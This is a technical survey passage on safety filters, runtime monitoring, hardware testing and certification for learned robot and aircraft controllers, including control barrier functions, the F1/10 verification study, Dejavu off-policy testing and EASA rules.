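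Learned controllers also had a backup when they flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in late 2022, in a programme run by the US Air Force and the military research agency DARPA. DARPA (2023) reports that a safety pilot was on board to take over, and that the flights differed in some ways from simulation. The trade publication The Air Current also describes an automatic layer that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the layer disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the pilots never had to use their own switch during the later dogfights, but this does not show how often the automatic layer intervened.

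### What the filter takes from its model

The designs differ in what engineers must verify beforehand and in what the proof then guarantees:

| Filter | Verified beforehand | Guarantee on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | An allowed command meets the condition at every state in the set | The state never leaves the set |
| Predictive | The terminal set, its controller and the limit on disturbances | The constraints hold from every state that has a plan |
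| Switching | The backup controller and the states from which it works | The state stays where the backup works |

Every entry in the last column depends on a model, because the filter has to predict what a command will do. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee is invalid if the plant deviates significantly from that model. For example, the barrier filter with α = 5 was designed on the reduced cart model. The policy v = −5d meets the barrier condition exactly, so the filter never changes a command. On the plant, which has a lag of 0.2 s, the cart hits the wall at about 3 m/s, as it did without a filter.

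A filter can require more knowledge of the model error than a single certified policy does. Its proof must hold for any policy, so an error bound measured along one policy's trajectories is not enough. Wabersich and colleagues assume a bound that holds, with a stated probability, at every state and every command. For nonlinear systems they suggest approximating the bound on a grid, which again becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

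### Holding a command between samples

A digital controller computes a command, holds it for an interval Δ, and then computes the next. Suppose the reduced cart holds v = −αd in this way. If d_k is the distance at sample k, then

d_(k+1) = d_k − αΔ·d_k = (1 − αΔ)·d_k.

The distance stays non-negative only if αΔ is at most 1. With α = 5 and Δ = 0.05 s, each interval reduces the distance by a quarter, so the cart never reaches the wall. With Δ = 0.25 s, a cart 2 m away receives a command of −10 m/s and hits the wall after 0.2 s, before the controller takes another measurement.

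The command met the barrier condition when the controller computed it, but *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that meeting the continuous-time condition only at the samples does not guarantee safety. That paper adds a margin for the error that can build up before the next sample. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that if this error is small enough, the state stays in a slightly larger set, so the cart would need an additional buffer.

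Another remedy is to predict the state at the end of the interval. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) requires

h(end) − h(start) ≥ −γ(h(start)) + δ,

where γ limits how fast h may fall. The buffer δ covers the time between samples, since a robot can be clear of a thin post at two consecutive samples and still clip it on the way. The end state comes from a model, so this condition corrects the sampling error but not the mismatch.

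Delay tightens the limit further. Suppose each command uses a measurement two intervals old, so that d_(k+1) = d_k − αΔ·d_(k−2). With α = 5 and Δ = 0.05 s, which was safe without a delay, a cart starting from rest 2 m from the wall now goes 28 cm past it. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) accounts for the held command in the safe set by computing the set for a backup controller that also updates only at the samples.

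### SHIELD

A learned walking policy controls dozens of joints through contacts with the ground, so a filter on its motor commands would need a very detailed model. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, place the filter above the policy instead. The policy is a black box that accepts velocity commands, and SHIELD changes those commands. Its reduced model has only the robot's position and heading:

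x_(k+1) = x_k + Δt·(u_k + d_k).

Here u is the commanded velocity and d is the difference between u and the actual velocity. A generative network learns the distribution of d from the robot's recent states and commands. SHIELD uses the mean of this distribution to correct the command, so that the robot walks closer to the intended velocity, and uses the spread to add a safety margin.

Since d is random, the barrier condition applies to the expected value of h:

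E[h(x_(k+1))] ≥ a·h(x_k), with 0 < a < 1.

A value of a close to 1 allows only a slow approach to an obstacle. Suppose the variance of h after one step is at most σ², and h never falls more than δ below its expected value. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

e^(m/δ) · (σ²K/λ)^(λ/δ²), where m = a^K·h(x₀) and λ = mδ + σ²K.

For K = 10, h(x₀) = 1, δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the bound is 18% with a = 0.9 and 0.02% with a = 0.99. An engineer chooses the acceptable risk, and the program solves for a.

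The bound depends heavily on σ. If the true σ in the second case is 0.1, the risk limit rises from 0.02% to 4%. Yang and colleagues take σ from data recorded while the robot walked without obstacles, and δ from the length of the robot's steps. The filter changes the commands most when obstacles are near, so the errors there may be different.

The guarantee also covers only a short time. In the simulation, K was 10 and each step lasted 0.01 s, so the bound applied to 0.1 s. A 20-second run contains 200 such periods. To limit the risk over the whole run to 1% by adding the risks of the individual periods, an engineer would have to limit the risk in each period to 0.005%. The simulated failure rate stayed well below the target, but it measured the share of unsafe time steps, which is normally smaller than the share of periods that contain a violation.

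Yang and colleagues tested SHIELD on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 40 kg. They used two walking controllers, the manufacturer's and one they had trained themselves, and collected about six minutes of data for each. The filter ran 100 times a second and kept the robot's centre 0.38 m from obstacles, modelled as cylinders of radius 0.3 m. When the robot followed a planned path without a filter, tracking errors made it hit obstacles. With an ordinary barrier filter, it either collided or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, it got past the obstacles, and outdoors it avoided people even when an operator steered it straight at them.

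These experiments demonstrate the method but give no failure rate, because the paper does not report the number of hardware trials. The proof holds only at the sampling instants and only for a single obstacle, while the tests included several obstacles at once.

### Enforcing joint and torque limits

A filter can also work directly on the joints if a good enough model is available. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, published in July 2026, use a quadratic program whose unknowns are the joint accelerations. Limits on position, speed, torque and the distance between body parts all become linear constraints on these accelerations. For a joint angle q with an upper limit q_max, the constraint is

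q'' ≤ −λq' + (λ²/(4ζ²))·(q_max − q).

The constant λ sets how quickly the joint may approach its limit, and ζ ≥ 1 adds caution. With λ = 10 per second and ζ = 1, a joint 0.1 rad from its limit and moving towards it at 0.5 rad/s must decelerate by at least 2.5 rad/s².

The filter calculates torques from the accelerations, using a model of the robot's masses. An observer estimates any torque not accounted for by this model, including contact forces, and the filter compensates for it. If the remaining acceleration error is at most e and the program always has a solution, a joint that starts within its speed limit exceeds that limit by at most e/λ.

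On a Unitree H1 humanoid, the official model file was wrong by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues improved it by adding known masses, then ran the robot for about a minute in each mode. The table gives violations per second for two versions of the filter, one that stays close to the policy's torques and one that stays close to the accelerations those torques should produce:

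| Limit | Policy alone | Filter matching torque | Filter matching acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The total fell by 92% with the better version, but almost all the improvement was in torque, which the robot could also limit by clipping the commands. Speed violations fell by only a quarter with one version and increased with the other. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, both versions eliminated every violation. Muraccioli and colleagues think the observer's delay when a foot strikes the ground contributes to the remaining errors.

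A Kinova robot arm is easier to model because its base is fixed. From an unfamiliar starting position, the policy alone drove the arm past a joint limit and triggered its built-in shutdown, but adding the filter kept the arm within its limits.

The filter does not enforce staying upright. In 200 simulated runs of the humanoid with an aggressive speed command, the policy alone usually ended the run by breaking a joint limit, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the humanoid broke no limits and the median rose to about 3 seconds, but every run ended in a fall.

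### How filters fail

The clearest failure occurs when the optimization problem has no solution. On uneven ground in simulation, the humanoid's constraints sometimes conflicted, with infeasibility rates of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. When this happened, Muraccioli and colleagues either damped the joints or went back to the policy with clipped torques. Neither fallback significantly changed how long the robot stayed up, and neither comes with a safety guarantee. The solver reports infeasibility, so engineers can log every occurrence. A predictive filter can fall back on its stored plan, which is a better option as long as disturbances have stayed within their assumed limits.

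If the model omits actuator limits, the program can return a command that the robot cannot execute. The sign of this is a commanded speed that stays above the measured one. Yamaguchi and colleagues found the problem when they rolled balls at a Unitree Go2 four-legged robot. They compared a slower predictive filter, a fast barrier filter, and a combination in which the barrier filter corrects the predictive filter's command. The share of trials without a collision was:

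| Test | Predictive | Barrier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball at 1 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Two balls at 1 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |

The barrier filter did not plan ahead, and it tended to make the robot back away from a ball until the robot could go no faster. Its model had no speed limit, so the calculation did not make the robot step aside earlier. The predictive filter planned to step aside but updated too slowly for fast balls. The combined filter still failed in a fifth of the three-ball trials. The theorem for the combined filter assumes that the robot tracks velocity commands accurately enough, the same condition that Cohen and colleagues impose on the low-level controller.

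Delay causes overshoot after each correction, as on the cart. Chattering, in which the command flips back and forth at almost every sample, has other causes. A robot midway between two obstacles may treat each in turn as the closest and steer away from it. Yang and colleagues smooth the barrier function to reduce this. A switching filter chatters if it returns control to the policy at the same threshold at which it took control away, so it should switch back at a threshold further from the boundary.

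A policy can also come to depend on its filter, as the *CBF-RL* network trained with the filter alone did. Collision counts don't reveal this while the filter works, but engineers can detect it by recording how often the filter changes a command and by how much. Frequent corrections mean the system spends much of its time near the boundary, where even a small model error can cause a violation.

### Monitoring and repairing the certificate

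Engineers can check a barrier condition on the real plant without a model by measuring how h changes from one sample to the next. When the lagged cart with α = 5 is released from rest 2 m from the wall, this check detects the first violation of h' ≥ −5h after 0.24 s, with the cart 1.09 m from the wall and moving at 5.5 m/s. The warning comes a quarter of a second before the crash, but stopping in time would take a deceleration of almost 14 m/s².

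*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses monitors to improve a policy and its barrier function when the equations of motion are unknown. One monitor flags every observed state that is unsafe or violates a barrier condition. Another uses a limit on acceleration to estimate how soon a violation could occur, so it can warn in advance. The method adds the flagged states to the training data and retrains the policy and barrier networks.

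They tested the method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The table shows the percentage of time for which each property held, averaged over 50 new runs:

| | Before repair | After repair with the first monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Drone outside the unsafe set | 93.99% | 99.13% |
| Barrier function non-negative | 87.03% | 100% |
| Condition on its rate of change | 45.38% | 90.66% |

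Flagging only the unsafe states raised the first figure to just 96.61%, so monitoring the barrier function clearly helped. But 0.87% of a two-minute run is still about one second in the unsafe set.

Yu and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee a correct policy or certificate, and that a repair could in principle make a policy worse, although they never saw this happen. A monitor checks only the states the system visits. Even in those states, the repaired barrier function fails its rate condition more than 9% of the time. It was also non-negative throughout the test runs, including while the drone was in the unsafe set, where a valid barrier function must be negative.

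## Testing on hardware and deciding whether to deploy

A monitor can reveal a failed certificate only once the machine is in service. To find out sooner, engineers can run a certified controller on the hardware under supervision and count the failures. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, did this with a small racing car, testing both networks that had passed formal verification and networks that had not. Their results therefore also show whether the proofs predicted how the real car behaved.

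### A verified racing car in two hallways

The car is an F1/10 model, a tenth of full size. It has to drive along a hallway and take a right-angled turn without touching the walls. Its only sensor is a lidar, which uses laser rays to measure the distance to the first obstacle in each direction. Ten times a second, a network takes 21 of these distances as input and sets the steering angle, up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle is constant.

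With the published parameters, the model of the car is

x' = v·cos θ, y' = v·sin θ, v' = 1.633·(2.4 − v), θ' = v·tan(δ)/0.45,

where x and y give the position in metres, θ is the heading, v is the speed in m/s and δ is the steering angle. The lidar model is simple geometry. A ray that meets a wall at an angle φ from the perpendicular returns D/cos φ, where D is the shortest distance to that wall. This formula is hard on a verifier because rays almost parallel to a wall are very sensitive to the car's heading. For a wall 0.5 m away, a ray at 80 degrees returns 2.9 m and a ray at 82 degrees returns 3.6 m. Near the corner a ray might also hit any of several walls, and the verifier has to follow each case separately.

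Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks of this kind, three for each combination of two sizes and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. DDPG trains one critic to estimate future reward, while TD3 trains two to make learning more stable. The reward penalised large steering angles on the straights, partly because smooth policies are easier to verify.

The aim was to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall. The proof covered 7 s of driving from any starting position in a 20 cm wide range in the middle of the hallway, and the model contained no disturbances. A tool called Verisig computed the reachable sets. It split the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide, or narrower if the proof failed, and each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. Seven networks passed. Of the other five, four ran out of time and the tool crashed on one, so none was shown to be unsafe. About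 a tenth of the computing time went on the network, and the rest on the car and the lidar. Verisig could not complete the proof for any network with 61 lidar rays, and a full scan has 1,081.

On the real car, each network made ten runs of 7 s in a hallway with the modelled dimensions, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with them uncovered. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the lidar registers open space in that direction, and the model left this out. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with the surfaces covered and in 76 of 120 with them uncovered. Regrouping the published results by algorithm and by proof gives:

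| Networks | Number | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All verified | 7 | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| All not verified | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 91% of runs and the others in 90%. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is "strongly correlated" with safe behaviour in conditions close to the model, but these figures do not show a correlation in the usual sense. They support only the weaker conclusion that the lidar model was accurate enough in the covered hallway for most runs to end safely, with or without a proof. Even there, the verified networks hit a wall in six of 70 runs, although in the model they could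 not come within 0.3 m of one. The count is also lenient, because a run that passed 5 cm from the wall would have counted as safe.

With the surfaces uncovered, the training algorithm mattered far more than verification. TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG networks in 22 of 60. Every TD3 network beat every DDPG network, which would happen by chance only once in 924 times if the algorithm had no effect. The verified networks were safe in 67% of runs, against 58% for the others, but only because five of the seven verified networks used TD3, compared with one of the five others. Among the TD3 networks, a proof made no difference, and among the DDPG networks, the verified ones did much worse than the rest, with 0 and 2 safe runs out of 10.

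The effort needed to verify a network may be a better warning of poor performance on hardware than whether the proof succeeds. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network is probably more sensitive to its inputs if the verifier has to use narrower pieces. The two verified DDPG networks needed pieces 0.2 cm wide and did worst on the car. However, the four networks that timed out even at 0.1 cm were safe in half their runs, so piece width does not reliably rank the networks.

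### What ten runs can show

If all ten runs are safe, the binomial bound at 95% confidence still allows a failure probability of up to 26%. If nine are safe, it allows up to 39%. Ten runs in the covered hallway are therefore too few to show that a network with 10 safe runs is safer than one with 8.

Small tests are much better at refuting a certificate than at supporting one. A single crash disproves a worst-case claim about the plant, provided the run met the claim's conditions. If a network crashes in all ten test runs, its true crash rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

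The 299 runs without a failure needed to support a 1% limit on the failure rate would take this car about 35 minutes of driving. That is practical, but the result would apply only to the conditions tested. One verified DDPG network was safe in nine of ten runs with the surfaces covered and in none with them uncovered. After a first batch without failures, engineers will usually learn more from changing the surfaces, the floor or the battery charge than from repeating the same run.

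Engineers can also learn more from each run by recording how close the car came to the wall. By the conformal argument, an eleventh run under the same conditions has a 10/11 probability, averaged over possible sets of ten runs, of staying at least as far from the wall as the closest of the first ten. Engineers could compare this distance directly with the 0.3 m in the proof, which they could not do with a count of collisions.

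### Modelling the sensor faults

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five random rays near the corner. Four networks were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. The same four had scored 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 on the car with the surfaces uncovered, so the simulated ranking roughly matched the real one. Neither training algorithm produced a network that could cope with the missing rays.

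Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, built a more detailed fault model from 115 of the recorded trajectories:

1. Estimate the car's position and heading at each moment of a recording.
2. Compute the ideal lidar scan for that position, and label a ray as faulty if the recorded distance differs from the ideal one by more than a threshold.
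3. Train a classifier to predict the faulty rays from the position, the heading and the ideal scan.
4. In the simulated scan, replace each ray that the classifier flags with the maximum range.

A network that generated the distances directly would be less suitable for verification. Its output changes continuously, so to go from 1 m to 5 m it would have to pass through distances that the lidar never returns, and the proof would have to cover them all.

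The fault model predicted the results of three controllers fairly well. They were safe in 80%, 90% and 90% of the real runs, and in 88%, 92% and 98% of the simulated ones. The model overestimated the safety of the fourth and worst controller, which crashed in every real run but survived 29% of the simulated ones. A larger classifier labelled every ray in every recorded scan correctly, yet it predicted a 74% safety rate for a controller that was safe in 90% of its runs on the car. Waite and colleagues used all the recordings for training and kept none for testing.

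They then added a second network that restores the faulty readings, and proved that one TD3 controller takes the turn safely under the modelled faults. The proof required splitting the starting range into 8,236 pieces, each of which took about three hours to verify. This closes a known gap in the original certificate, but they did not run the new system on the car. Without the extra network, the controller had already been safe in nine of ten uncovered runs. They also describe all four controllers as already verified, although verification had timed out for two of them in the 2019 study, including the one that crashed in every uncovered run. The fault model links reflections to positions in one hallway, so it may stop being valid if someone moves a metal cabinet.

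### Judging a new policy from the old one's data

Every hardware test exposes people or equipment to a policy that may be unsafe. If a safe policy already runs the machine, engineers can use its recordings to evaluate a replacement before it runs. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, weights each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the replacement is than the current policy to choose the same actions.

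Suppose the cart has to choose once between braking hard and braking gently. It hits the wall in 1% of cases after braking hard and in 5% after braking gently. The incumbent policy brakes hard 80% of the time, and the candidate would do so 60% of the time. The weight is therefore 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for hard braking and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for gentle braking. The weighted average over the incumbent's runs is

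0.8 × 0.75 × 1% + 0.2 × 2 × 5% = 2.6%,

which is exactly the candidate's own collision rate, 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%. The calculation does not use the simulator, and nobody needs to know the 1% and 5% beforehand, because the recordings supply the collisions.

In a longer run, the weight of a cost at step t is the product of the ratios for all the actions up to t:

weighted cost = Σ γ^t·ρ_t·c_t, where ρ_t = Π (candidate's probability of the action)/(incumbent's probability of the action).

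These products can become huge, since ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024. A few runs would then dominate the average. Dejavu cuts off any weight above a limit ρ_max, which was about 2.7 in the experiments, and training penalises candidates whose actions differ greatly from the incumbent's.

### A test that can stop at any time

To turn the weighted costs into a bound, the program plays a betting game. Let Y be the weighted cost of one run, divided by its largest possible value so that it lies between 0 and 1. To test whether the mean of Y could be m, the program starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

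1 + λ(m − Y),

where it chooses the stake λ before looking at the run. If the true mean is m, the game is fair. By the same argument as for supermartingale certificates, the capital then reaches 1/α at any time with probability at most α. If the true mean is lower than m, a suitable stake makes the capital tend to grow. The candidate passes when the capital reaches 1/α with m set to the cost limit. For α = 0.05, the capital has to grow 20-fold.

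Because α limits the risk across all checks combined, the engineer can check after every batch. With an ordinary confidence bound, each extra check would give an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck.

The test needs many runs because the weighted costs can vary so widely. In one benchmark, a simulated running robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit, and the expected discounted cost must not exceed 5. With γ = 0.99, the discounted costs of a run can add up to 100, and the weights can raise this to 272. Even if the incumbent never incurred a cost, the first test would need about 430 runs. A candidate whose expected cost is close to the limit needs many more. A poor simulator tends to produce such candidates, so it increases the amount of real data needed.

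### The assumptions behind the test

Tangri and Calliess prove their result under four assumptions:

- The cost at each step lies between 0 and a known maximum.
- The weights never exceed ρ_max.
- Neither recordings of the current incumbent nor the results of its tests influence the training or choice of the candidate.
- The first policy is safe, either by construction or because it has passed a similar test on its own runs.

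Because of the third assumption, if engineers use the incumbent's recordings to correct the simulator and then train a candidate in the corrected simulator, they can't use the same recordings to test that candidate.

The second assumption did not hold in the experiments, so the theorem does not cover these runs as they stand. Without a cut-off, the weights average exactly 1 at every step, so any shortfall is the amount the cut-off removed. The average was 0.80 for the running robot and 0.92 and 0.98 in the other two benchmarks. The cut-off makes the candidate look safer than it is, by at most the sum of γ^t times the shortfall at each step. If the shortfall were 0.20 throughout a run, the bound could be too low by 20, four times the cost limit. The true error is probably smaller, because early weights are products of fewer ratios and early costs are discounted least.

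Even small updates can cause this problem. Suppose the cart's incumbent adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s to its commands, and the candidate uses the same noise but commands 0.01 m/s less at every step. After 200 steps, the cut-off would remove about 29% of the average weight. If the incumbent adds no noise, as with the original rule u = −αd, the method does not work at all, because the recordings then contain only the incumbent's own action in each state and no data on what happens after any other action.

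The test must also account for costs that could arise after a recording ends. If the largest cost per step is 1, it adds γ^H/(1 − γ) for a recording of H steps. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.004 after 1,000 steps but 36.6 after 100. One benchmark has runs of 100 steps and a cost limit of 1.4. The added amount alone exceeds that limit, so a candidate can pass only if no costs arise after the run ends.

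### Sharing the risk among successive updates

A company that improves its policy every month will run many tests. If each has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the combined risk eventually becomes large. Dejavu therefore fixes a total α for the lifetime of the system. In the simplest schedule, test k gets the share

α/((k + 1)(k + 2)), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

With a total of 0.05, the first three tests get 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. The shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests follow. The hundredth test gets only five in a million. But the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the test's share, so the hundredth test needs about 3.3 times as many runs as the first, other things being equal.

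Dejavu improves on this schedule in two ways. When a candidate fails, the next test can reuse the same recordings, with new ones added if necessary. When a candidate passes, its share of the risk budget carries over to the next test. This is valid because the budget limits the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy. If the promoted policy is safe, its test has used none of that budget. If it is unsafe, a failure has already happened, and a second one doesn't change whether there has been at least one. During an unbroken run of promotions, the share tends towards 0.65 times the total instead of zero.

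### How Dejavu performed

Tangri and Calliess ran their experiments entirely in simulation. They trained candidates in three simulators and tested them in altered versions that stood in for the real system. For example, the altered running robot had motors 10 to 30% stronger. In another benchmark, a robot that had to avoid hazards also acted one step late. The lifetime risk was at most 10%, with 7.5% for all the updates and 2.5% for the initial policy.

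Over 20 repetitions of each benchmark, Dejavu stayed within this risk limit and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older test of the same kind was safe but barely improved the policy. An algorithm that learned directly on the "real" system earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. It used no real data in the comparison, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty weight on the altered systems and did not count those trials. Twenty repetitions are too few to confirm a 10% limit, since even 20 without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of 14%.

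Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million steps of the incumbent's operation for the running robot. At 50 steps a second, that is 53 hours. A fleet of delivery robots could collect this in a day while doing its normal work. Collecting it with a single laboratory robot would be harder, because the proof requires independent runs from the same distribution of starting states, so something has to reset the robot after every run.

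"Safe" here means only that the expected discounted cost is below the limit. A running robot that breaks the speed limit in 5% of its steps, in every run, meets the cost limit of 5. Engineers who want to bound the probability of a collision can instead count only the first contact, without discounting. By the same formulas, they would then need about 2,000 incumbent runs without a contact to show, with 97.5% confidence, that a candidate collides in at most 1% of runs. That is more than five times the 368 such runs they would need if they ran the candidate itself.

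Tangri and Calliess also assume that the real system does not change. If a motor weakens over the winter, recordings from the autumn no longer match the plant. They leave systems that drift, or that run continuously without resets, to future work.

### What aviation regulators ask for

In European aviation, the authorities decide whether a company may deploy a controller, even if it has used all of these methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition that supplements the rules for small aeroplanes. Special conditions add requirements where the ordinary certification rules don't cover a new technology. A company that wants to put a neural network in an aircraft system has to plan its development to meet all the applicable objectives in the agency's guidance on machine learning, and show that it has met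 them.

The guidance has four parts: trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability, and mitigation of the remaining safety risks. They are meant to address, among other things, whether the training and test data are correct and representative, how robust the network is, and whether it has unintended functions. A worst-case proof or a bound on the failure probability could support the case for robustness, but the company would have to provide separate evidence that the model behind it is representative.

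Requirements about data are hard to apply to reinforcement learning. As Tambon and colleagues note, it has no fixed dataset, because the policy generates its own data by interacting with its environment. The nearest equivalent is the simulator, together with the starting states and parameters sampled in it. An applicant would probably have to justify those choices as other applicants justify an image dataset.

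Software standards are also hard to apply to neural networks. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, can require tests of every condition that contributes to a decision in the code. A network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so such tests reveal little about it. Tambon and colleagues also describe an alternative that the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced. It requires that the specification captures what people want, that the system meets it under foreseeable conditions, and that anything beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. In 2021, Tambon and colleagues found no clear checklist for these requirements and no sign of wide adoption. The F1/10 crashes show why the second requirement matters, because reflective surfaces in a hallway are foreseeable even though the model left them out.

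EASA is now writing general rules, which its terms of reference base on the second issue of its guidance. EASA wrote that issue for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA says the third issue adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, but still labelled it a proposal when presenting its approach at a conference in September (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period for the first proposed regulations closed in March and that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

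The proposed aviation rules respond to the EU AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the act's obligations for AI used as a safety component in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The full requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to toys and medical devices, but for aircraft, cars and trains they mostly take effect through each industry's own rules. A system already in service when these obligations begin falls under the act only if its design later changes significantly.

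### When a certificate should lapse

A significant change of design is a sensible legal trigger, but a certificate can lose its value without one. Nobody altered the racing car between the two sets of runs. Uncovering the reflective surfaces was enough to reduce one verified network from nine safe runs to none. Engineers therefore need to list in advance the changes that end a certificate's validity, including changes outside the machine:

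| Change | What no longer holds | What to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, even from rounding | Proofs and test results for the old network | Verify the new network or run new trials |
| New sensor, or surroundings that affect its readings | The model of the measurements | Measure the sensor errors and repeat the proof |
| Slower computer or communication link | The assumed sampling time and delay | Measure the delay and compare it with the assumed limit |
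| Heavier load, worn motor or weaker battery | Possibly the bound on model mismatch | Repeat the measurements, and the proof if they exceed the bound |
| New starting area or task | The initial states or their distribution | Extend the proof or draw new test runs |
| A measured error above the certified limit | The disturbance assumption | Find the cause and establish a new limit |

Engineers can reuse some of the safety evidence after retraining a controller. The proof for a run-time filter still holds, and one-step measurements of model mismatch remain useful within the measured region, but engineers have to repeat any measurements made over whole runs. Keeping these kinds of evidence separate reduces the work needed for frequent updates.

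Slow wear is harder to handle because no single event triggers a review. For the cart, engineers can build in a check for wear at every start. The policy with α = 1.78 that aims to stop 0.1 m short of the wall is safe for any lag up to 0.3 s when the cart starts from rest 2 m from the wall. It first commands −3.38 m/s, and after one control step of 0.02 s the cart should be moving at 0.26 m/s if the lag is 0.25 s. If its speed is below 0.22 m/s, the lag has grown beyond 0.3 s and the certificate no longer applies. The cart can then stop at once, while it is still almost 2 m from the wall.

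The engineers could then repair the drive or slow the policy down. Lowering α to 1.3 would keep the cart clear of the wall for lags up to 0.4 s, which can be proved from the lagged cart's equation of motion alone. A learned network may have no single number to lower, so its engineers would need a slower policy verified in advance, or they would have to take the machine out of service until they renewed the certificate.
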